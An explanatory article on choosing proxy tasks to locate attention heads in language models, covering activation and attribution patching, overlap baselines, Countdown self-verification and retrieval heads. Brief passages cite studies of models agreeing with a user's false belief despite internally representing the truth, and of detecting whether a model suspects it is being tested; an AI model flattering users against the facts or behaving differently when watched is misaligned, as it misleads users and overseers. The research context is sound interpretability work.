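# Choosing proxy tasks for locating model components, and whether the results transfer to other tasks

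## What a proxy task is and how model components are located with it

A proxy task is a simple task that researchers use in place of a broader behaviour to find the parts of a language model behind that behaviour. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. For example, to find which parts of a model matter for reading long documents, a researcher gives the model a small task with short, checkable answers, scores every part by its effect on those answers, and keeps the highest-scoring parts. The researcher then assumes that the same parts matter for long documents in general. This assumption has to be tested, and most of the evidence on it concerns attention heads, one kind of component, in open-weight transformers, whose parameters anyone can download.

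Researchers use a proxy task because a behaviour such as reasoning over a long document is too varied to attribute directly to particular components. One question may require a date from page three and another a comparison of two chapters, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. No single number measures success, and an average over such prompts mixes many different computations. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this as the usual reason for studying a clearly defined behaviour. The circuit, meaning the set of components that accounts for the behaviour, is then easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vaguely defined behaviour. For long documents, a common proxy is a lookup task, in which the model must return one fact planted in filler text. Researchers call the attention heads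 that fetch this fact retrieval heads.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that all components share. Each vector starts as the token's embedding. Then, layer by layer, the components read from the stream and add their output to it. An attention head reads information from earlier tokens and writes a transformed version at the current token. An MLP block works on one position at a time and is made up of many small units called neurons. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position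 into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

This structure lets researchers change one head's output, run the rest of the computation, and measure how much the logits change.

### From a behaviour to a short list of heads

A much-used example is the indirect-object task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A model has to supply the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right word is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied the task for its own sake in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It would become a proxy task if someone used the heads involved in it to explain a broader ability, such as keeping track of the characters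 in a story.

Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also gives weight to continuations that are neither name. The task thus has the features emphasised in arguments about proxy design: a fixed rule, a model that almost always follows it and only two answers to compare.

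The logit difference has practical advantages over accuracy or probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which raises the logits of both names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the metric separates the choice between the names from the prediction that a name comes next. It also registers partial contributions, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer flips. However, the difference can also rise when an intervention damages the model indiscriminately and lowers the logit of a wrong answer that the model had favoured, which makes the damaged component look helpful.

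The next step is to build pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt changes one thing and keeps the rest. For instance, in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer becomes "John". Components that track which name occurs twice behave differently on the two prompts, while the search misses components that recognise English, or a sentence about giving, because they behave the same on both. Another corruption uses three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and it reveals the heads that detect repetition itself. The choice of corruption therefore determines what the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is not evidence about behaviour outside the prompts that produced it, so any claim that the result transfers to other tasks needs separate evidence.

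The way the prompt is corrupted also affects which components are found. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared name swaps with random noise added to the token embeddings. On the indirect-object task, the two methods picked out different heads under every metric they tried. Noise gave a negative score to a head that Wang and colleagues had found to help, probably because it pushed the model into states that real text never produces. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps.

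After choosing the prompts and metric, the researcher scores every component. The oldest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a neutral value and measures how much performance drops. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a roughly constant input. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays the same. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which the task depends on.

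Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from a different prompt. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored clean value, and record the logit difference once more.

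The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Here LD is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If LD is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the head scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change LD, and a score of 1 means it restored LD to its clean value.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can rank the same model's heads differently on the same prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two heads that feed a third component. If either head alone is enough for the right answer, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring either one repairs the output. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one damages the output, but restoring only one has no effect.

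The drawback of activation patching is cost, since every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, avoids the repetition by treating the model as locally linear. In the notation that Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, use for reasoning models, the estimate is

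ΔL ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a_clean

where L is the metric, a_clean is the component's output on the clean prompt and a_patch is the value that a patch would put in its place. The gradient ∂L/∂a_clean gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the output changes. Suppose that patching would shift a head's output by 2 units in a direction along which the logit difference falls by 0.4 per unit. The estimate is then −0.8. Two forward runs and one backward run supply these quantities for all components at once.

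Nanda found that attribution patching approximates activation patching decently for head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream, and meant it for exploration. Its errors can change which heads are selected. Kramár and colleagues trace many misses to attention weights already close to 0 or 1, where the local gradient is close to zero even though a larger change would have an effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 by attribution patching would miss it. Kramár and colleagues advise screening with attribution patching and then checking the leading components with activation patching. This check removes components that only seemed important, but it does not recover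 those ranked too low to be checked.

The researcher chooses how many components to keep, often a fixed percentage, and takes those with the highest scores. The researcher also decides whether to rank by size alone or take the sign into account, since some heads push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads that do so strongly. Ties can also affect the selection. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that many heads in its models received identical scores, and that the overlap between top-10 lists fell sharply when tied heads were selected at random.

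### Testing the list

Scoring components one at a time only suggests which ones matter as a group. To test the group, researchers remove the selected components together, on prompts that were not used to select them, and compare the damage with that from removing random components. They need this comparison because removing anything from a network tends to hurt it. Li and Subramani draw their control set from outside the circuit and match the circuit's size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. The mix matters because a single MLP block can affect the output more than many heads combined. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task.

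In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make a model follow a false statement in the prompt instead of the fact it learned in training. Suppressing the top five such heads lowered the rate of following the prompt by 83 percentage points in the base version of Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network, the late layers, left the rate almost unchanged, so general damage to late layers cannot explain the effect.

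Removing an important head may understate its normal contribution, because models contain backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had been inactive took over part of the job. A head's score also describes its effect only while the rest of the model is unchanged. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one site at a time generally cannot determine whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head changed. They ran the additional interventions needed to answer this for one connection in the indirect-object circuit, and the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The one-at-a-time score therefore carries over well for that pair, but other pairs need to be tested separately.

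Wang and colleagues applied the whole procedure to the indirect-object task, with much manual tracing of paths between heads, and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Simple patching would not have been enough to find them. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time, swapping names and measuring the logit difference, only one of the three main copying heads stood out.

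### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose now that the heads come from a proxy task and the interest lies in a second task. Researchers who say that the heads transfer may mean any of the following:

- Ranking transfer: the same components rank high on both tasks.
- Ablation transfer: removing the components found on the proxy task harms the second task more than removing comparable random ones.
- Improvement transfer: altering those components, by amplifying, silencing or retraining them, improves the second task.

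Ablating heads that rank highly on two tasks may affect performance on only one of them. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the heads of Gemma-2-2B on two tasks: agreeing with a user's false belief and telling true statements from false ones. Each head's score was the size of the difference in its output between two conditions. Of the top 15 heads on each task, 13 were the same. Although these shared heads carried a signal about truth on both tasks, zeroing them raised the rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% and left accuracy in judging statements almost unchanged, at 70% compared with 69% before.

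A low patching score also doesn't show that a component is unimportant. A head may do work that every prompt requires, such as marking where a sentence begins. It writes the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching gives it a score near zero, but zero ablation could still ruin the answer. Li and Subramani also stress that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them. Removing random components as a control doesn't rule this out, since most of them are not critical for any task. Only removing components found on unrelated tasks can distinguish a specific link between tasks from general importance.

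A component that a task needs may already work as well as it can, so changing it may not improve performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that causal scores did not identify the best MLP layers for editing a model's factual knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also searched for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal raises accuracy. In the small model SmolLM3, removing such a set raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on held-out problems. These heads would fail a transfer test that requires ablation to lower accuracy, even though removing them helps.

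Nguyen and colleagues also give a simplified model in which the same alteration has opposite effects on two tasks. The tasks share an input feature that the model should ignore on the first task and give full weight on the second. Training on both at once gives the feature half weight, which minimizes the total error, and under the conditions of their proof it also concentrates the feature in particular heads. Setting the weight to zero eliminates the error on the first task but quadruples the squared error on the second. An improvement on the proxy task therefore doesn't show whether the same alteration will help or harm another task.

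### How much overlap chance produces

Claims of ranking transfer rest on counting shared components, and a count means little without a baseline. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so keeping the top 5% on each of two tasks gives two sets of 51 heads. If the sets were random, each head in one would have a 51 in 1,024 chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap would be about 2.5 heads. The union would then hold about 99.5 heads, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.026.

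| Heads shared, of 51 | Share of each set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (chance) | 5% | 0.026 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 39% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 59% | 0.42 |
| 40 | 78% | 0.65 |

The index is well below the share of heads the two lists have in common, so an index of 0.42 means that they agree on more than half their entries. If the heads were selected at random, the number in common would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, with a standard deviation here of about 1.5 heads. An overlap of 30 is about 18 standard deviations above the mean. The index expected by chance also depends on the fraction p of components kept. It is roughly p / (2 − p), which is 0.026 at 5% and 0.18 at 30%, so an index of 0.2 is impressive only at 5%.

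Even so, overlap above uniform chance is weak evidence that two tasks share mechanisms, because important heads often cluster in certain layers. If both sets were drawn at random from the upper half of the network, they would share about 5 heads, twice the figure above. Pandey therefore also tests against random sets matched by layer, and finds that even unrelated tasks, on sentiment and topic, overlap at 4 to 7 times the uniform chance level. An overlap has to exceed that level to support a claim that two particular tasks share mechanisms.

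In practice, the highest Jaccard index to expect between two tasks is below 1, because circuits differ even between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on such variants and obtained mean indices between 0.30 and 0.66. These figures are only a rough guide to the overlap between heads, since they refer to the top 5% of connections, but an index of 0.42 between two tasks would fall within that range. Changing the scoring method can reduce the overlap more than changing the variant does. Li and Subramani applied two gradient-based methods to the same tasks, and the resulting sets of heads and MLP blocks had an index of only 0.23.

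## Arguments for deterministic rules, elicitation and a small answer set

Researchers choosing a proxy task for attribution tend to look for three properties. A deterministic rule fixes the right answer to every prompt, the prompts reliably elicit the target behaviour, and the output space is small, ideally one token out of a few. This list summarises common practice, and no single paper appears to argue for all three together. Conmy and colleagues, who favour clearly defined behaviours, come closest, but they don't require a rule or a one-token answer. (The term "proxy task" also has another use. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it means a test on which researchers measure the progress of their own methods.)

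All three properties make the measurement cleaner, but none makes the result relevant to the target behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy and fail on the target. For example, a model could find a planted fact by searching for a word that the question repeats. This would pass a lookup task but fail when a question paraphrases the document. The paper was responding to proxy tasks in Google DeepMind's sense, but the argument applies equally to attribution.

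### A rule that fixes the answer

When a task follows a deterministic rule, a short program can compute the right answer to any prompt, so researchers can generate as many labelled prompts as they need. For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) produced about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions by listing every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers.

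The rule also gives the answer to an altered prompt, which activation patching needs. Conmy and colleagues describe a task by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any ending from 18 to 99 obeys the rule that a war ends after it starts. For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues used a start year ending in 01, which allows almost any ending, so the components that behave differently on the two prompts are those that respond to the "17". For a question about an author's attitude, there is no procedure for finding a single edit that would reverse the answer and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

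Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if the altered indirect-object sentence contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

A rule can also make the intermediate steps predictable, so a researcher knows which token to examine for a particular operation. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) used symbolic solvers to write out complete searches, including the dead ends, for Sudoku and the number game Countdown. Such search trees are much harder to build for open-ended mathematics or programming, and the researchers instead took the steps for a set of mathematics problems from a stronger model.

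Without a rule for classifying reasoning steps, a person or model has to label them. *ATTNPO* (2026) looked for attention heads that focus on essential reasoning steps and ignore redundant ones. It used three language models to label each step and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. This reduces labelling errors, but it probably also removes borderline steps and so selects heads that separate the clear cases.

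A proxy task with known answers is most valuable when the target behaviour's answers can't be checked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers most need interpretability tools for questions whose answers they can't check any other way, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, and that nobody knows how far to trust the tools in those cases. It recommends practising on questions with the same structure whose answers can be checked, but adds that such a proxy is useful only to the extent that the factors it can check overlap with those that matter in real use.

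#### What wrong labels cost

Random label errors weaken attribution scores by a predictable amount. Take a task with two possible answers, and let d be a head's true average effect on the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. A labelling error swaps the two answers, so the recorded effect on that prompt has the opposite sign. If errors affect a share q of the prompts at random, the average becomes

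recorded effect = (1 − q) · d + q · (−d) = (1 − 2q) · d

Each head's measured effect falls to 80% of its value with correct labels when 10% of labels are wrong, to half when 25% are wrong, and to zero when 50% are wrong.

The factor is the same for every head, so random errors don't change the expected ranking. They do make the ranking harder to measure, because the differences between heads shrink while the variation from prompt to prompt doesn't. Telling two heads apart as clearly as without errors takes at least 1 / (1 − 2q)² times as many prompts, which is about 1.6 times as many when q is 10% and four times as many when q is 25%.

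Errors that cluster on certain prompts are worse, since they can reverse the ranking. Suppose half the prompts are hard and 30% of their labels are wrong, while the easy half has no errors. Head A has an effect of 1.0 on hard prompts and 0 on easy ones, so its true average is 0.5. Head B has an effect of 0.8 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, so its true average is 0.4. The errors cut A's recorded average to 0.2 and leave B's at 0.4, so B ranks above A. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would not correct this.

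#### What a rule leaves open

The researcher's rule may not be the one the model follows. In an example from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a prompt shows that [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, then asks about [6, 1]. The answer is 6 whether the rule is "take the even number" or "take the first number". The study also used prompts that fit only one of the two rules, and the three heads it lists for the "even" rule are different from the three it lists for the "first" rule. A score of 100% on the ambiguous prompts would therefore not show which heads the model used.

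To separate the two rules, a researcher needs prompts on which they give different answers, such as [1, 6] after examples that fit only one of them. This is a simple case of the requirement of Joshi and colleagues, which is hard to meet because someone has to think of the alternative rule first.

The larger drawback of requiring a deterministic rule is that many target behaviours don't have one. For example, deciding whether a summary is fair or a reply is too flattering takes judgement. A researcher who insists on a rule has to study something narrower.

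### Prompts that elicit the behaviour

A model must be able to do a task before anyone can find the components that do it. Mueller and colleagues say that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model performs well on both the original prompts and their counterfactuals. If the model processes a counterfactual incorrectly, patching copies values that don't contain the information the researcher expects.

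High accuracy isn't enough, however, because a model may reach the right answer without using the mechanism being studied. In the following constructed example, the target mechanism runs on 30% of the prompts, and a shortcut, such as repeating the most recent name, gives the right answer on the other 70%.

| | Effect where the target mechanism runs (30%) | Effect where the shortcut runs (70%) | Average effect |
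|---|---|---|---|
| Target head | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut head | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The shortcut head ranks first, even though the target head matters more whenever the target behaviour occurs. Raising the share p of prompts that trigger the target mechanism can correct the ranking. The target head ranks first once 1.0 · p exceeds 0.6 · (1 − p), which happens when p passes 37.5%. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would only make the estimates of 0.30 and 0.42 more precise. Discarding the prompts that the model gets wrong wouldn't help either, since the shortcut's answers are right.

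A single token can switch a model from one mechanism to another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with models trained on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt determines how to find the answer. Under one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a queried token and return the token after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the prompt and return an answer memorised in training. The prompts are otherwise identical. In six models, circuits found under one cue kept 99.9% accuracy on fresh prompts with the same cue, but did worse on prompts with the other. Pooling the prompts would have averaged over two circuits. The pooled circuit could still reproduce the model's behaviour, as happened in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where a circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks did so on both.

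These models were deliberately trained to learn two routes, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Evidence from ordinary models is less direct. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the indirect-object task in three models with about a billion active parameters or fewer, all of which preferred the right name almost 100% of the time. The most important heads were of a different type in each model. They attend to the previous token in Pythia 1B, suppress the repeated name in OLMo 1B, and copy the right name in OLMoE 1B-7B. Near-perfect accuracy therefore does not identify the mechanism, and a researcher moving to a new model has to repeat the search. Wording may also matter within a single model, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits depend on the sentence template.

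Prompts that fail to elicit the behaviour are still useful for comparison. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compared indirect-object prompts on which GPT-2 small ranked the right name first with prompts on which it did not. The heads Wang and colleagues identified lost much of their credit on the failed prompts. Components in the first layer ranked high on both sets, probably because they contribute the same thing on every prompt. Attribution on the successful prompts alone would have credited both the heads and these first-layer components.

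Requiring reliable behaviour also rules out studying models too weak for the task and prompts on which a capable model fails, even though those failures may be the reason for the research. Researchers can train the model on the task, but training changes the model they are studying. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for the smallest circuit that came within five percentage points of the whole model's accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning on a task, that circuit was about half as large as in the unmodified model, and it was smaller in 24 of 32 combinations of task and model. The list of heads found in a fine-tuned model may therefore be short partly because of the fine-tuning.

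### One answer token from a short list

When the answer is a single token, the metric is one number at one position, so every component is scored on the same prediction. Mueller and colleagues made sure each name in their indirect-object sentences was a single token in every model they tested. If "Mary" took one token and "Bartholomew" three, comparing their logits at one position would compare a whole name with the start of another. *Circuit Condensation* applies the same idea to four tasks, counting an answer as correct if the right token outranks a fixed list of alternatives at one position.

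The set of answers can contain more than one right token. In the task about the length of a war, 82 of the 100 two-digit endings are right. Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of the right endings and subtracted those of the wrong ones. This works because the researcher can list all the answers beforehand.

Free-text answers can be correct in too many wordings to list. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to "Paris" and 40% to "The capital is Paris". If removing a head that affects only style moves 20 percentage points from the short wording to the long one, the probability of "Paris" falls by half. The head then appears to store knowledge about capitals, even though the model is right as often as before.

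Length creates a similar problem. The log-probability of a reference answer y with T tokens, given a prompt x, is a sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}), for t = 1 to T

In a ten-token answer, one token might state the fact while the other nine supply the grammar. Ranking heads by their effect on the answer's total log-probability would then place a head that adds 1.0 to the fact token below one that adds 0.15 to each of the other nine, for a total of 1.35. The later tokens may also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the question. In Conmy and colleagues' example prompt, "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model can supply "ley" by copying the earlier name.

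Letting the model write freely and having another model judge the result causes several problems. The judge makes mistakes, which reintroduce wrong labels, and the gradient used in attribution patching does not pass through sampled text in the usual way. An intervention early in the answer also changes the words that follow, so after a few tokens the clean and patched runs no longer match position by position.

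With a small answer set, the search may find heads that handle the answer format. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the correct answer and connect it to a letter. If the counterfactual prompt only reorders the options, the correct letter changes but the required knowledge does not, so patching will favour the heads that connect answers to letters, even if the researcher wanted the heads that supply the knowledge. Such heads can have a large effect on scores. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head from Llama-3.2-3B lowered scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests by 28 points, with little loss on most other tasks. A fixed set of labels raises the same concern outside multiple choice, since *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that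 recognise which labels are possible from heads that learn which label an input should get.

### Countdown and the search for self-verification

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a careful choice of task can simplify the search for model components. It examines how a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, checks its own work. In ordinary reasoning, the check can come at any point and in any words.

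Lee and colleagues chose Countdown, in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. The game requires search, as many reasoning tasks do. Just as important, the prompt states the target, so they could predict that some attention heads would attend to it when the model had a result to check against it.

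They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to play the game, following the reinforcement learning recipe of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. They rewarded it for reaching the target and for putting its reasoning between set tags. Such training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which is usually a drawback. Here it produced a model that lists its attempts one by one and ends each with "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The token after the opening bracket is either "this" or "not", so the long chain of thought contains a series of two-way choices, and arithmetic determines which choice is right.

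#### From 576 heads to three

Lee and colleagues first narrowed the model's 576 attention heads to those that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had just produced a correct result. They report 33 such heads in the main text but 25 in an appendix.

To narrow the list of heads, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to tell solved attempts from unsolved ones. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% after the first few layers. In each layer, they took the 50 MLP output vectors most similar to the probe's "solved" direction. Some of these vectors promote words such as "success" and "correct". The researchers then scored each head on the list by how strongly its weights would activate these vectors later in the model. They disabled the heads one at a time, in order of score, until the model failed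 to verify any solution properly, which took three heads, all in layer 17.

Lee and colleagues tested the chosen heads on 300 problems that the model had originally solved and confirmed. They disabled the heads whenever the model was about to give a verdict, and counted how often it failed to confirm a correct solution within 100 tokens. With all 33 heads disabled, or only the three, the model failed almost every time, calling correct solutions wrong and continuing to try. As controls, they disabled random sets of 33 and three heads, averaging five draws for each size. Disabling the three chosen heads also reduced most of the "solved" vectors to around zero or below, which supports the proposed path from the heads through the vectors to the verdict.

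This is good evidence that the verdict depends on these heads. But they were turned off only when a verdict was due, so the test doesn't show whether the model also needs them for arithmetic or for reading the prompt. The search also began with heads that attend to the target number, as the hypothesis predicted, so it could not have found a head that helps in some other way.

The three heads are one of several sets that disable verification. When Lee and colleagues ordered the candidates by attention to the target, they needed eight heads, and with two other orderings they needed 17. Only one head, number 14 in layer 17, appears in all seven of the sets they list. They therefore describe the heads as a critical component of verification and don't claim to have found the whole circuit.

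#### Tests in other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in the original Qwen2.5-3B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, neither of which had the special training. They put five worked examples of Countdown in the prompt so that each model would use the same format for its verdicts.

In the original Qwen model, disabling the 33 heads still disrupted verification almost every time, counting partial failures, in which the model rejects a correct solution and later accepts it. Disabling the three heads disrupted it less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The smaller circuits that *Circuit Condensation* found after fine-tuning fit this explanation, though that training was supervised and the tasks were simpler.

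The 14-billion-parameter model gave a weaker result. Lee and colleagues lowered the attention threshold to 5% to allow for the longer prompt. This selected 552 of 1,920 heads, which their scoring method reduced to 351. Disabling either set mostly caused partial failures, in which the model rejected the right solution, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. Disabling the smaller set worked better, so some of the 552 heads probably don't help with checking. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. At 10%, full failures fell to 0.4% and partial failures to 25%, while at 2.5% the model more often stopped following the format.

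Disrupting self-verification therefore took three of 576 heads (0.5%) in the specially trained model but 18% of the heads in a general one, and even then the general model usually recovered. The short list of heads reflects the specially trained model at least as much as it reflects self-verification. The study also varied only the model, since every test used Countdown. Lee and colleagues note that many tasks require a model to check an answer against general knowledge, with no target number in the prompt to look back at. They expect a similar mechanism there but did not look for it.

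### How the MIB benchmark chose its tasks

Lee and colleagues chose one task to suit one question, whereas Mueller and colleagues needed a set of tasks to compare methods for locating components. They therefore looked for variety in the type of reasoning, the difficulty and the answer format. They chose two tasks, identifying indirect objects and arithmetic, because researchers had studied them extensively, and two others because researchers had not. They were concerned that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may develop methods that work only on those tasks.

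The less studied tasks are both multiple choice with four options. One is a synthetic set of 260 questions about colours, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The prompt states the answer, so the task tests little besides the format. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with 5,000 easy items and 2,500 harder ones. Mueller and colleagues analyse the two parts separately because models do much better on the easy one.

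Every prompt has fixed counterfactuals, so the same comparison is used for all methods. The arithmetic questions come in six wordings so that results don't depend on one template. For the indirect-object task, a private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. These precautions test whether a circuit holds up on new examples of its own task, a narrower question than whether its components matter on another task.

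Mueller and colleagues also checked whether each model could do each task. They report the share of correct answers when the model writes its most likely continuation, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Indirect objects | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
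| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 small meets the elicitation criterion only for indirect objects, the task on which researchers have studied it most. Its 3% on ARC is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters, so it must usually have failed to produce a valid letter. The largest model has the lowest score on indirect objects, which may reflect the scoring more than the model's ability. Scoring by free generation counts reasonable continuations such as "the" as errors, so a model that looks suitable by the logit difference can look unsuitable by this measure.

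The two multiple-choice tasks are useful together because they share a format but require different knowledge. Heads that matter for both the colour questions and ARC may handle the format, while heads that matter only for ARC may supply the scientific knowledge. Li and Subramani include both tasks in their comparison of circuits, pairing each question with a minimally altered version that has a different answer.

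## Experiments that change the proxy task for retrieval heads

Several research groups have used different proxy tasks to find retrieval heads, and their results are some of the best evidence on how much the choice of proxy matters. However, the groups often changed the rule for scoring heads along with the task, so a new list of heads may reflect the new task, the new scoring rule or both.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test and the copying score

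The usual proxy is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The tester plants a short statement (the needle) at a random position in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. For example, the question might be "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" and the needle might be a statement that the best thing to do there is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

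Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to define retrieval heads. They count a head as copying a token if two conditions hold when the model writes it. The token must belong to the needle, and the head must give its highest attention to that same token inside the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

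retrieval score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model. The tests combined three sets of needles and haystacks, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. In the four model families they studied, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Later work, such as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), still uses this score.

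The test has most of the properties that researchers look for in a proxy. The needle determines the right answer, the researcher knows where it is, and capable models almost always find it. Wu and colleagues also checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory. The model writes free text, so the output space is not small, but correct answers usually copy the needle closely.

The retrieval score records only where a head attends and whether the attended token matches the one being written. It does not measure the head's effect on the answer, as a patching score does. Wu and colleagues tested that effect separately by masking heads, a form of ablation. In the conference version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6% on the needle test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked.

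The retrieval heads also affected performance on a task other than the needle test. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 questions about recent news articles and measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2 points and masking 100 lowered it by 23.1, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

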